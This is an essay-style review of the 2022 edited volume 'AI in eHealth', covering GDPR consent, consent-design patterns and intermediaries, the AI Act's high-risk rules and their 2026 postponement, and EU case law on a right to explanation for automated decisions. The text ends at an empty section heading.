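# "AI in eHealth: Human Autonomy, Data Governance and Privacy in Healthcare" (Cambridge University Press, 2022)

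## The book, its editors and its reception

*AI in eHealth: Human Autonomy, Data Governance and Privacy in Healthcare* is a collection of fifteen chapters on the law and ethics of artificial intelligence in health care. eHealth means health care and health research that rely on digital tools such as apps, wearables, electronic records and remote consultations. Cambridge University Press published the hardback in September 2022, in the series Cambridge Bioethics and Law, and the paperback on 26 October 2023.

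Three of the five editors are lawyers and two are epidemiologists. Marcelo Corrales Compagnucci works on information technology law at the University of Copenhagen, Mark Fenwick on international business law at Kyushu University in Japan, and Nikolaus Forgó on IT and intellectual property law at the University of Vienna. Michael Lowery Wilson is an injury epidemiologist at the University of Turku in Finland, and Till Bärnighausen is a professor of epidemiology at the Heidelberg Institute of Global Health. Each editor co-wrote at least one chapter besides the joint introduction.

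In that introduction, *Mapping the Digital Healthcare Revolution*, Corrales Compagnucci, Wilson and colleagues (2022) aim to examine AI in medicine from the perspective of several disciplines and to arrive at practical proposals. They ask how much control patients should have over their data, how AI will affect confidentiality in research, and how different legal systems will affect the makers of medical technology. They expect AI to improve diagnosis and make treatment more personal, but also list obstacles. Medical IT systems exchange data poorly, and devices make mistakes, particularly when new. AI systems may also collect and pass on sensitive data in ways that patients do not expect, without giving them proper notice or a real choice.

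The editors also see a difficulty in what they call precision public health, which uses detailed data and predictive software to find health risks in particular groups and aim measures at them. It might bring cheaper prevention to people without insurance or a nearby clinic. But because it serves populations, the editors ask how to reconcile it with individuals' consent and privacy without reducing anyone's choice.

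### Structure

The fourteen chapters after the introduction are divided into four parts. Part I is about health apps and platforms, many of them from companies with more expertise in software than in medicine. Part II covers data protection, especially consent and trust. Part III is about the risks of the new knowledge that AI extracts from medical data. Part IV covers conflicts between regulation, innovation and ethics in practice, for instance in hospitals and between doctors and patients.

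| Part | Chapter | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2. Technology-Driven Disruption of Healthcare and "UI Layer" Privacy-by-Design | Corrales Compagnucci, Fenwick, Haapio, Minssen, Vermeulen |
| I | 3. Social Media Platforms as Public Health Arbiters | Celedonia, Wilson, Corrales Compagnucci |
| I | 4. Promoting the Use of PHR by Citizens and Physicians (PHR: personal healthcare records) | Teramoto |
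| II | 5. Privacy Management in eHealth Using Contextual Consenting | Kortesniemi, Pöyry-Lassila |
| II | 6. Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection Law | Hoeren, Niehoff |
| II | 7. AI Technologies and Accountability in Digital Health | Thelisson |
| III | 8. The Principle of Transparency in Medical Research | Forgó, Wagner |
| III | 9. The Next Challenge for Data Protection Law | Meszaros |
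| III | 10. A Global Human Rights Approach to Medical Artificial Intelligence | Lebret |
| IV | 11. Doctors Without Borders? | Lüttringhaus |
| IV | 12. Organisational Readiness for the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Hospitals | Schuessler, Bärnighausen, Jani |
| IV | 13. Regulating the "Benefits" of eHealth | Stauch |
| IV | 14. Data Protection Implications of Forensic Genealogy | Dervanović |
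| IV | 15. Health Research, eHealth, and Learning Healthcare Systems | Harmon |

The introduction does not fully match this list. The editors count four chapters in Part IV, which has five, and give chapters 12 and 14 older titles that the authors later changed.

The editors call the book's mix of disciplines its "unique selling point", and the contributors include people from medicine, management, philosophy and computer science. Still, at least eight of the fourteen chapters are mainly about legal rules, mostly European ones. Two of the editors, Corrales Compagnucci and Fenwick, made a fairly modest claim for the collection in *AI in Digital Health*, a November 2022 post for a health law centre at Harvard. They presented the themes of its four parts as areas where more research is needed.

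Chapter 12 differs somewhat from the others because its subject is management. Schuessler, Bärnighausen and Jani (2022) observe in their summary of *Organisational Readiness for the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Hospitals* that many hospitals in the EU are unprepared for AI, and they propose an AI Readiness Index for Hospitals. Managers could use it to compare their hospital with others, and governments could use it to direct technology policy and measure whether the policy works. They think an index of hospitals might be more informative for policymakers than a national average, though they acknowledge that indices have their own conceptual problems.

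### The law the book starts from

The book's main legal reference point is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. It protects personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. That person is called the data subject, here usually the patient. Most duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. A hospital, an app company or a university can be a controller.

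A controller needs a legal ground to process personal data, and consent is one of six. Article 4 of the GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes. The data subject can withdraw it at any time. The rules are stricter for health data, which Article 9 forbids anyone to process unless an exception applies. The exceptions include the patient's explicit consent, medical care, public health and scientific research. A hospital can therefore often use a patient's record lawfully without asking for consent under data protection law, though consent to the treatment itself is a separate matter. Improving consent can achieve only a limited amount, because much processing of health data never depended on it.

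Controllers must also be transparent, telling people in clear and plain language what they do with the data and why. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with some exceptions. Lawyers disagree about whether these provisions together create a right to explanation, a claim to learn how the software reached its result. Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start, a duty known as privacy by design. Chapter 2 proposes extending this duty to the user interface, the part of a product that patients see and operate.

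Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues credit the GDPR's rule on automated decisions as an attempt to respond to AI, and they note the regulation's potentially global reach. But they criticize it as too abstract to distinguish properly between different medical uses of AI. An app that warns its owner about an irregular heartbeat, a hospital program that ranks emergency patients and a research model trained on old records raise different problems, but the GDPR applies the same general definitions and principles to all of them.

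The editors fairly describe the GDPR as abstract, but they do little to show that this does harm. They give no example of two medical uses of AI that it wrongly treats alike. The provisions they cite next, which let researchers process health data, do distinguish by the purpose of the processing, though not by the kind of AI. The European Data Protection Board, the EU's joint body of data protection authorities, explained these provisions in its April 2020 guidelines on COVID-19 research. General wording also spares legislators from rewriting the law for each new technology. To remedy the abstraction, the editors call for more cooperation between disciplines, which would not make the regulation any less abstract.

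Their second reference point is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group set up by the European Commission published on 8 April 2019, after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments. The Guidelines have no binding force. They contain an assessment list with seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
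- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The editors place human autonomy, privacy and data governance "at the core" of these requirements, and the same three terms appear in the book's subtitle. The subtitle most likely comes from the Guidelines, though "human autonomy" could also come from the World Health Organization's June 2021 guidance on AI for health. The editors cite that guidance too, and the first of its six principles is the protection of human autonomy.

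### The AI Act, from draft to postponement

The AI Act was still a draft when the editors wrote. The European Commission had proposed it on 21 April 2021, with rules that depended on the risk of each use of AI. It would ban some uses. Makers of high-risk systems would have to meet requirements before and after sale, such as good training data, human oversight and adequate information for users. For uses with limited or minimal risk, the editors expected little more than voluntary codes of conduct. Because its duties varied with an AI system's purpose, the draft partly addressed their complaint about the GDPR.

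The EU published the final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, on 12 July 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, legislators had added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, to the 2021 proposal. The final law kept the proposal's four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of high risk.

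Medical AI can enter the high-risk category in two ways. The usual way is through product law: the software is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment before sale. The other is through a list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, which includes the triage of emergency patients. The two groups have different deadlines, and in 2026 the EU moved both. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the text. The law firm Taylor Wessing sets out the change:

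| High-risk systems | Earlier date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

More than four years after the book appeared, the high-risk rules do not yet apply to the makers of medical AI. One reason is that the official European technical standards are late. These standards matter in practice because a company that follows them can presume that it complies with the Act. The two standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

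The postponement has not settled how the Act and medical device law fit together. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, had asked for a single procedure under the existing device regulations and reported with disappointment in May that medical devices would stay under the high-risk rules. However, the amending law allows the Commission to limit particular duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) regards the whole reform as a missed opportunity and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks Brussels only bought time, because the Act itself demands too much of high-risk systems.

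Criticism also comes from the opposite side. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted on a reform of the device regulations themselves. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned that day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Inspection companies earn money from such checks, so the association has a financial interest in the matter, but its warning shows that the place of medical devices under the Act could still change.

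### Reception

Five professors praise the book in reviews on the publisher's page. I. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School calls it an excellent volume on some of the most important legal and ethical issues of AI in health care. Cecilia Magnusson Sjöberg of Stockholm University sees it as a sign that eHealth is becoming a legal field of its own. Dan Jerker B. Svantesson of Bond University expects it to interest readers well beyond the law, and Lee A. Bygrave of the University of Oslo congratulates the editors on its breadth of perspectives. Wolfgang Kilian of Leibniz University Hannover is convinced by its analysis of how medical data are used for care and for other purposes such as research, and he wants policymakers in Europe and elsewhere to take up its recommendations.

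These are endorsements, which publishers collect to sell books. They show that established specialists were willing to support the book publicly. None of the five mentions a weakness or discusses a particular chapter's argument, so they help little in judging whether the proposals would work. A web search found no independent review in a journal.

The publisher's page for *AI in eHealth* listed six citations in April 2025. That is few for a book two and a half years old, but scholars often cite single chapters of an edited collection, and this total may not include those citations.

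In its publication register, the University of Turku classifies the introduction and chapter 3, *Social Media Platforms as Public Health Arbiters* (Celedonia, Wilson and Compagnucci, 2022), as non-refereed book chapters. Wilson, who works at Turku, co-wrote both. The university's classification of its staff's work does not cover the other thirteen chapters or show how Cambridge University Press assessed the manuscript.

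## Consent and the patient's control over data

Under the GDPR, consent must be informed and freely given, but a patient installing an app usually sees a long text with an "Accept" button. To improve this, "AI in eHealth" proposes clearer screens (chapter 2), a service that helps patients decide (chapter 5) and a reward for sharing records (chapter 4).

### Platforms enter health care

Chapter 2, *Technology-Driven Disruption of Healthcare and ‘UI Layer’ Privacy-by-Design* (Corrales Compagnucci, Fenwick and colleagues, 2022), begins by describing a change in who provides health services. It defines a platform as an organisation that uses digital technology to connect groups of users, such as buyers and sellers, and earns commissions or advertising revenue by doing so. It calls the largest platforms "Super Platforms" and describes two that have moved into medicine.

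Tencent, the Chinese company behind the WeChat app, began offering health services in 2014. Its users could book doctors, consult them online and pay hospital bills, and more than 38,000 medical institutions could deliver services through its platform. Under a partnership with the British start-up Babylon Health, users could also message their symptoms and get an online consultation. Apple's Health app combines step counts, heart rate, weight and other measurements from the phone, the watch and other companies' apps. In November 2019 Apple added a Research app with three health studies. These examples show the market as it was when the chapter's preprint was written, dated 27 May 2020 (Corrales Compagnucci, Fenwick and colleagues, 2020).

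"AI in eHealth" raises concerns about the business model in which a company collects and analyses data about its users to sell targeted advertising, but it gives little evidence of this model in health care. It states that platforms often enter the sector by buying start-ups, but its Tencent examples are partnerships and its Apple examples are Apple's own products. It also does not show that either company used health data for advertising. Its argument about consent does not depend on this evidence, because the argument applies to any app that collects sensitive data under terms that users do not read.

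The book is more convincing on that point. In 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council live-streamed a reading of the terms of 33 apps, the number on an average Norwegian's phone. The reading took more than 30 hours, or 32 according to the headline of a news report listed in the bibliography of *Platforms, Apps and Digital Health* (2022), the first part of the book. The Council's digital policy director called the state of such terms "bordering on the absurd".

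### Legal design and its patterns

Privacy by design has traditionally focused on the code layer, for example by making software collect as little data as possible. Because patients cannot see this layer, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues want designers to take the same care with the user interface, which they call the UI layer.

Their method is legal design, which applies user-centred design to legal information, documents and procedures. The designer first finds out what users need, then reduces the message to its essentials and makes it clear. Good solutions become design patterns, which have names and which others can reuse. The architect Christopher Alexander and his co-authors collected such patterns for buildings in 1977. Software engineers later adopted the idea, and lawyers have since applied it to contracts and privacy notices. The chapter covers five main kinds:

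- Question headings replace legal titles with the questions that readers ask, for instance about how long a company keeps their data.
- Tables set out who receives the data and why, so that readers can scan and compare.
- Timelines show the moments at which a company collects data.
- Layered notices start with a short summary, and readers click to see the details.
- Just-in-time consent moves the question from installation to the moment when the app needs particular data.

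Four of the chapter's six pictured examples come from the privacy policy of Juro, a contract software company. They show that a company can make its privacy policy easier to read, but none of them involves health data.

It is also unclear how much the proposal adds to the law. As the five lawyers point out, the GDPR's recitals already call for information that is concise, easy to understand and, where appropriate, visual. The proposal is mainly a method for meeting this requirement, which is still useful because lawyers and software developers have struggled to turn the legal principles into products.

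Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues take the iPod as a model of simplicity because its designers removed most of the buttons found on other music players. The comparison is weak because a listener can enjoy a song without knowing how the player works, whereas a patient who consents needs to know what happens to the data. The authors even recommend a friendly interface that "can hide the complexity", which would let whoever chooses what to hide decide what the patient knows.

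### A staged consent for a Parkinson's study

The chapter's best medical example is a consent process that Sage Bionetworks, a research organisation in Seattle, created for a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. A prospective participant opens the app and moves through a series of screens, each covering one topic with short passages of text and pictures. At the end she chooses how researchers may use her data, and the app can require her to pass a quiz before she consents.

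The chapter's sources include the website of mPower 2.0, a later version of the study. *The mPower study, Parkinson disease mobile data collected using ResearchKit*, by Sage's researchers (Bot, Suver and colleagues, 2016), describes the original mPower, which opened in March 2015, in more detail. The app's screens explained the activities, the sensor data, the risks to privacy and the right to withdraw, and they warned that the study was not a treatment. Participants chose whether to share their data only with the study team and its partners or with qualified researchers worldwide. The app had no default, so everyone had to make this choice actively.

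Participants then answered five questions about the study's aims, their rights and data sharing. Anyone who made a mistake went back to the beginning and could try again without limit. Participants had to answer all five questions correctly before they could see the full consent form, sign it and confirm an email address.

Doerr, Truong and colleagues (2017), in *Formative Evaluation of Participant Experience With Mobile eConsent*, examined what participants had understood. During the first six months 9,846 people enrolled, and the app regularly asked them how to improve it. The researchers analysed 3,875 usable comments from about 1,700 people. Some participants understood the study well, but others had missed basic points despite passing the quiz. One asked whether the exercises worked against Parkinson's disease. Another wanted to take a break "if that's permissible", although two of the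 five quiz questions were about the freedom to skip tasks or leave. Among the commenters without Parkinson's disease, 594, or about half, raised questions or concerns about their role as healthy controls.

These comments cannot show how common misunderstanding was, because most participants did not comment. The researchers also did not compare the app with a paper form. But they concluded that comprehension remained a challenge, even though they worked for the organisation that had designed the consent process. A quiz can check whether someone remembers a fact a minute after reading it, but that is less than understanding what the study will involve. A quiz can also put people off. In one study covered by the systematic review *Implementation of Electronic Informed Consent in Biomedical Research and Stakeholders’ Perspectives* (2020), participants asked designers not to make it feel like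 a test.

### Whether clearer notices work

Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues show examples of timelines and layered notices but do not measure whether people who see them understand more or choose differently. The closest evidence comes from medical research, where several teams have compared ways of asking for consent.

Cohen, Byrom and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent*, reviewed 35 studies with 13,281 participants. Twenty of the studies compared participants' understanding after electronic and paper consent, and none found paper better overall. The reviewers gave ten of these 20 studies their highest rating for method. In six of the ten, people who used the electronic version understood at least some points significantly better, and the other four found no significant difference.

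The gains can be small. In a 2016 study of 200 people by Simon and colleagues, the format accounted for only about 2% of the variation in understanding. In 2021, Simon's team found no overall difference in a study of 501 people, and those who used the electronic version felt less sure that they had understood. Three of the five reviewers worked for AstraZeneca or Signant Health, companies with a business interest in clinical trials, so the favourable tone of their conclusions calls for some caution.

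Adding video to a clear consent text may not improve comprehension. In the 2026 randomised trial *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, people received either a text alone or the text with one of three videos, featuring a physician, a patient or an animation. The researchers measured comprehension in 884 people who had agreed to take part. With the text alone, 87.3% scored at least five out of seven, compared with 83.9% to 87.2% with the videos, and none of the differences was significant. Most people already understood the text, so the videos could not have improved the scores much.

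Results for layered notices are less encouraging. *The Healthy Pregnancy Research Program*, a study run through an iPhone app in 2017, used short consent screens with a "learn more" option. Depending on the topic, only 0.4% to 3.8% of people opened the longer text. They did so more often for potential risks and future research, which suggests that a few used the option as intended. Of the 6,558 people who saw the first quiz question, 3,777 (58%) passed, though an unknown number were only trying out the app.

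People who understand a privacy notice do not necessarily choose differently. *Can the obstacles to privacy self-management be overcome?* (Lehtiniemi and Kortesniemi, 2017) cites a 2013 experiment by Kelley and colleagues in which people made choices that better protected their privacy when they got privacy information at the right time. This experiment supports just-in-time consent more directly than the studies of comprehension do.

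Overall, good electronic consent seems at least as clear as paper consent, and sometimes clearer. But most of this evidence concerns consent to research, where ethics boards normally check the explanation. A company that profits from its users' data has less reason to explain well how it uses that data, and the chapter offers no evidence that such companies would use the patterns in their customers' interest.

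### The smart pill

Health data often pass through several devices before the patient learns anything from them. Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues illustrate this with the smart pill, an electronic sensor about the size of a medicine pill. Their examples include Proteus Discover and Abilify MyCite. The data move in four steps:

1. The patient swallows the sensor, with a medicine or as part of one, and it records information such as whether the patient has taken the drug.
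2. The sensor's data go to a phone or tablet, and from there they can go on to a remote server.
3. Software analyses them for patterns, trends and anomalies.
4. An app or a doctor explains the result to the patient.

Consenting to the use of a sensor pill is difficult for the patient at every step. It is uncertain how much the sensor's data will reveal, the technical process is complex, and somebody has to translate the results into plain language. "AI in eHealth" argues that a well-designed interface can guide the patient through these steps, but it does not show one for the pill. Such an interface could include a timeline of when the sensor records and ask for the patient's consent just before the doctor receives the data.

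"AI in eHealth" lists problems that no interface can solve, including cybersecurity, ownership of the data and transfers abroad. Only better engineering can reduce a security risk, even if the app tells the patient about it. A patient may also find it hard to refuse a pill that a doctor recommends, however clearly the app explains it.

"AI in eHealth" concedes in its last paragraph that users' choice will depend as much on the platforms as on the law. App companies have to cooperate, and some require users to give up their data for other purposes in exchange for access. This considerably weakens the main claim. If patients can only accept the terms or go without the service, a better notice helps them understand the terms but not change them.

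### Eight obstacles and the consent intermediary

Lehtiniemi and Kortesniemi call this problem non-negotiability. It is one of eight obstacles that they found in the research on privacy self-management, the legal model in which each person weighs the costs and benefits of every use of their data. They rated each obstacle by how far new tools could remove it:

| Obstacle | Why it makes decisions hard | Rating |
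|---|---|---|
| Timing and duration | People decide before any harm appears, and their consent usually has no end date | Solvable |
| Non-negotiability | People must accept all the terms or go without the service | Solvable |
| Scale | Reading the privacy policies of every website a person visits in a year would take 80 to 300 hours | Solvable |
| Aggregation | Companies combine data and infer facts that nobody agreed to disclose | Challenging |
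| Downstream uses | Data reach people and serve purposes that nobody foresaw | Challenging |
| Cognitive demands | Even well-informed people weigh such costs and benefits poorly | Challenging |
| Social norms | Refusing can mean missing out on ordinary social life | Insuperable |
| Social data | One person's data also reveal things about others | Insuperable |

"Solvable" here means practical rather than easy. The patterns in chapter 2 mainly help with scale and cognitive demands, and just-in-time consent helps with timing. The last two obstacles remain as long as each person decides alone. Genetic data are the clearest medical example because a patient who shares them may also reveal a relative's risk of hereditary disease.

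Lehtiniemi and Kortesniemi examined one possible remedy, the consent intermediary. This is a service where a person can give, review and withdraw consent for many data users in one place. Some intermediaries store the health data themselves, while others only keep track of the permissions. A hacker who breaks into the first kind may obtain the health data as well as the list of consents.

"AI in eHealth" argues that an intermediary helps patients only a little by putting everything in one place. Tools built on top could help more, such as recommendations, reminders to review old decisions and automatic settings. The intermediary could also organise its users to bargain together for better terms, which no individual patient can do. But it may have its own interests and could steer people towards choices that serve those interests.

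Kortesniemi, Lappalainen and Salka (2018), in *User Attitudes towards Consent Intermediaries*, tested a prototype consent intermediary with 23 people, average age 27, from a Finnish university campus. The participants used a tablet to connect a running app to a diary app, manage the flow of data between health services and withdraw a consent. Before the test, 6 participants wanted a tool to control where their data went. Afterwards, 18 said they needed something like the prototype.

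This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers had built the prototype themselves, they had no comparison group, and people tend to be polite about something they have just been shown. The participants were young, were not recruited as patients, and mostly had a background in design or another non-technical field. Their reaction to the simplified version, which offered recommended settings on a slider, is more informative. Only 2 people preferred it, while 16 preferred the detailed view. Eleven found the slider unclear, though a few thought they might use it once they knew the system better.

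### Does a recommender support autonomy or replace it?

In chapter 5, *Privacy Management in eHealth Using Contextual Consenting*, Kortesniemi and Pöyry-Lassila (2022) combine recommendations and intermediaries. According to the publisher's summary, they propose that AI recommend consent decisions and that people make them in the context of using their health data. For example, a patient might decide whether to share blood pressure readings while looking at them with a doctor. The patient would then have a clearer idea of which data the decision covers.

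A well-timed request for consent also has a drawback. Lehtiniemi and Kortesniemi observed that people often disclose data for an immediate benefit, while harm may develop slowly. A patient who wants an answer from the doctor now is in a good position to see what the data contain, but perhaps not to think about who will hold them in ten years.

*Recommendations and Automation in the Consenting Process* (Kortesniemi and Kremer, 2018) compares four ways of giving consent under the GDPR, which differ in how much people leave to a recommender. In the first, people find the information and choose every setting themselves. In the second, they get advice from a source they choose but still enter the settings by hand. In the third, the recommended settings are already on a slider, and people choose a position and press the consent button. In the fourth, an AI assistant learns their preferences and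 gives or withdraws consent for them without asking.

Kortesniemi and Kremer considered the first three feasible, though they had doubts about the slider. The GDPR does not accept silence or pre-ticked boxes as consent, and people must consent to each purpose separately. A slider could meet these requirements only if the recommendations were independent and the details were easy to see and change. They judged the fully automatic assistant "a step too far" because it would profile a person and use the profile to make decisions with legal effects, which the GDPR restricts. Explicit consent could in principle authorise this, but they doubted that an earlier general permission could count as a specific and informed decision about a later use. This objection would remain even if the assistant predicted people's wishes very accurately.

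There is a good argument for letting people delegate more decisions about their data. They already rely on doctors and lawyers for decisions they cannot fully assess, and few would say they lose their autonomy by doing so. Someone facing hundreds of consent requests may have more control by relying on a trusted adviser than by agreeing to forms unread. But this holds only if the person chose the adviser, can overrule it and knows whose interests it serves. An app company that recommends the settings for its own app does not meet the last condition. Even an honest adviser gains power over its users, because most of them will probably accept what it suggests.

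A useful test of automatic consent, mentioned by Kortesniemi and Kremer, is whether its decisions differ much from those the person would make with a full manual form. The Finnish experiment did not measure this. Researchers could do so by asking patients to decide for themselves first and comparing their answers with the recommendations. Until someone does, advice that patients actively accept seems compatible with autonomy. An assistant that consents for them replaces their decision with a prediction of it, and Kortesniemi and Kremer warn that if choices became entirely predictable, consent could become a meaningless formality.

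### Tokens for sharing health records

Patients may also need a reason to share their data. Chapter 4, *Promoting the Use of PHR by Citizens and Physicians* (Teramoto, 2022), discusses personal healthcare records (PHR), the health data that citizens keep themselves. Doctors give better care when they can see a patient's past records, so Teramoto wants governments to encourage citizens to fill in their personal records and share them with their physicians. According to the publisher's summary, the chapter proposes mathematical schemes for legal incentives, and its subtitle refers to a token for citizens. The idea respects autonomy insofar as citizens remain free to refuse, but a valuable reward would put more pressure on poor people than on rich ones. Doerr and colleagues explain that medical researchers are wary of financial incentives for this reason. When participants in their Parkinson's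 study asked for motivation, none of the comments mentioned money. They wanted feedback, games and access to their own data, which a health service could offer with less risk of buying consent.

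## Explanation and accountability when software judges patients

A patient who has consented to the use of her data may later want to know why software gave her a low priority for treatment or marked her as a suicide risk, and who is responsible if the software was wrong. "AI in eHealth" deals with the first question mainly in chapter 6 and with suicide detection in chapter 3.

### Deriving a right to explanation

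The abstract of chapter 6, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection Law* (2022), describes the right to explanation as a right of patients that helps to maintain their trust in physicians, but the chapter itself never mentions patients or doctors. Hoeren and Niehoff write about people who are refused a loan by a bank or turned down for a job. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions also apply to hospitals, so most of the argument is relevant there, but readers have to apply it to medicine themselves.

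The two lawyers read Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban on fully automated decisions with serious effects. They call the ban a "blunt sword" because a controller may still automate a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. They expect these exceptions to become the norm.

Hoeren and Niehoff rely on the GDPR's information rules. Articles 13 and 14 oblige the controller to tell people about automated decisions, and Article 15 lets people ask about them. All three articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Hoeren and Niehoff interpret this phrase by its purpose, which is to let people object effectively. People can do so only if they understand how a decision was made, so Hoeren and Niehoff conclude that the controller must disclose the criteria behind each decision.

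They do not discuss Article 22(4), which forbids fully automated decisions based on health data unless the patient has explicitly consented or a law allows them for reasons of substantial public interest. A hospital therefore has fewer exceptions to rely on than a bank.

### What the patient would learn

Explaining a decision is hard when it comes from a neural network, a program that learns its own criteria from examples. Hoeren and Niehoff consider four methods:

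- The controller could publish the network's original structure. They reject this because the network changes as it learns.
- It could describe the training data. They reject this too, because the data do not show which criteria the network drew from them.
- Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation works backwards through the network and colours the parts of an image that counted for or against the result. On an X-ray, it might highlight a shadow on the lung.
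- Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME) changes the input slightly many times, records how the result changes and fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around that one case. After a refused loan it might name unemployment and debt. A patient might learn that her age and kidney values counted most.

They accept an approximation of this kind if it meets current technical standards. The controller must also warn people that other criteria, possibly discriminatory ones, may have influenced the result.

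*AI in eHealth* is partly mistaken in its objection to publishing the network. It assumes that the network keeps changing while in use, but a manufacturer can freeze a network after training and could then publish the exact version that assessed the patient. The better objection is that the patient would learn nothing from millions of numbers.

Hoeren and Niehoff also play down the conflict with trade secrets. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to make the credit agency SCHUFA disclose its scoring formula. They reply that competitors cannot exploit a formula without the source code. But a competitor that knew the criteria and their weights could write its own code.

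### When a doctor makes the final decision

Hoeren and Niehoff argue that a decision remains fully automated unless a person considers its content. Merely pressing "OK" is not enough, and neither is correcting the network during training, which they compare to maintenance.

Under this test, a decision still counts as automated if the doctor approves the program's results without reading them. Article 22 no longer applies once the doctor examines the patient and weighs the program's advice, and the patient then normally loses the right to learn about the program's logic. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where software usually advises a doctor. Patients would also find it hard to prove that a doctor had not really considered the result, since the signature looks the same either way. Hospital records of how often doctors depart from the software's advice could help, but Hoeren and Niehoff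 do not propose this.

### The objection and the Court's answer

Some lawyers deny that the GDPR contains a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi made the best-known case for this view in 2017. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's introductory text, which guides interpretation but is not binding. The binding Article 22(3) mentions human intervention, the right to express a view and the right to contest the decision. Articles 13 and 14 usually require information before any decision exists, so "the logic involved" could mean just a general description of the system. Critics read the same words in Article 15 the same way.

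Hoeren and Niehoff do not answer this objection, but the EU's highest court has since done so in two cases about credit. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 22 for the first time, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

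The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had said that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. It had also warned of a gap in protection: SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it did not make the decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

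This contradicts chapter 6, in which Hoeren and Niehoff argued that Article 22 does not cover scores from outside agencies because they only prepare a decision. In medicine, the ruling could cover a risk score that a software company sends to a hospital, if the staff almost always follow it. The Court has not decided such a case, and a doctor has more reason than a bank to depart from a score, because she owes each patient an individual judgement.

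In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. It reasoned that people could not properly use their right to contest the decision without an explanation. Hoeren and Niehoff had made essentially the same argument from purpose.

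The Court also ruled that the explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret.

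The part of chapter 6 on LIME now looks doubtful, because the Court requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", whereas LIME produces a simplified imitation of the network. The judges did not discuss such methods, but a hospital that relied on one might have to show that the imitation matched the network in the patient's case.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, contains a separate right to explanation. People can ask an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers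 decisions that a human makes based on the system's output.

However, Article 86 covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, according to the text in force since July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 86*). The annex includes systems used for emergency triage, eligibility for public healthcare services, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. Medical devices usually count as high-risk through the product laws in Annex I instead (International Bar Association, *AI based medical devices*). Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) treats AI devices from class IIa upwards as high-risk, but not the simplest class I devices or those that hospitals make for their own use. An AI program that helps a doctor diagnose cancer can therefore be high-risk without giving the patient any right under Article 86.

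The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. AlgoSoc takes this to mean that the GDPR right comes first. For patients, the two laws work out roughly as follows:

| Situation | Explanation under the GDPR | Explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone ranks emergency patients | Yes | Not needed, because the GDPR applies |
| A nurse ranks them with the software's help | Only if the software's result is decisive | Yes, if the GDPR gives no right |
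| A doctor makes a diagnosis with an AI medical device | Only if the software's result is decisive | No, unless Annex III also lists the use |

In the last situation, patients depend mainly on the doctor's ordinary duty to inform them about their treatment. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC demands meaningful explanations of all AI decisions that affect consumers individually, which is more than Article 86 gives patients. Even where patients have a right to an explanation, neither law specifies what makes one meaningful in a clinic, as Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*.

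### Can an explanation mislead?

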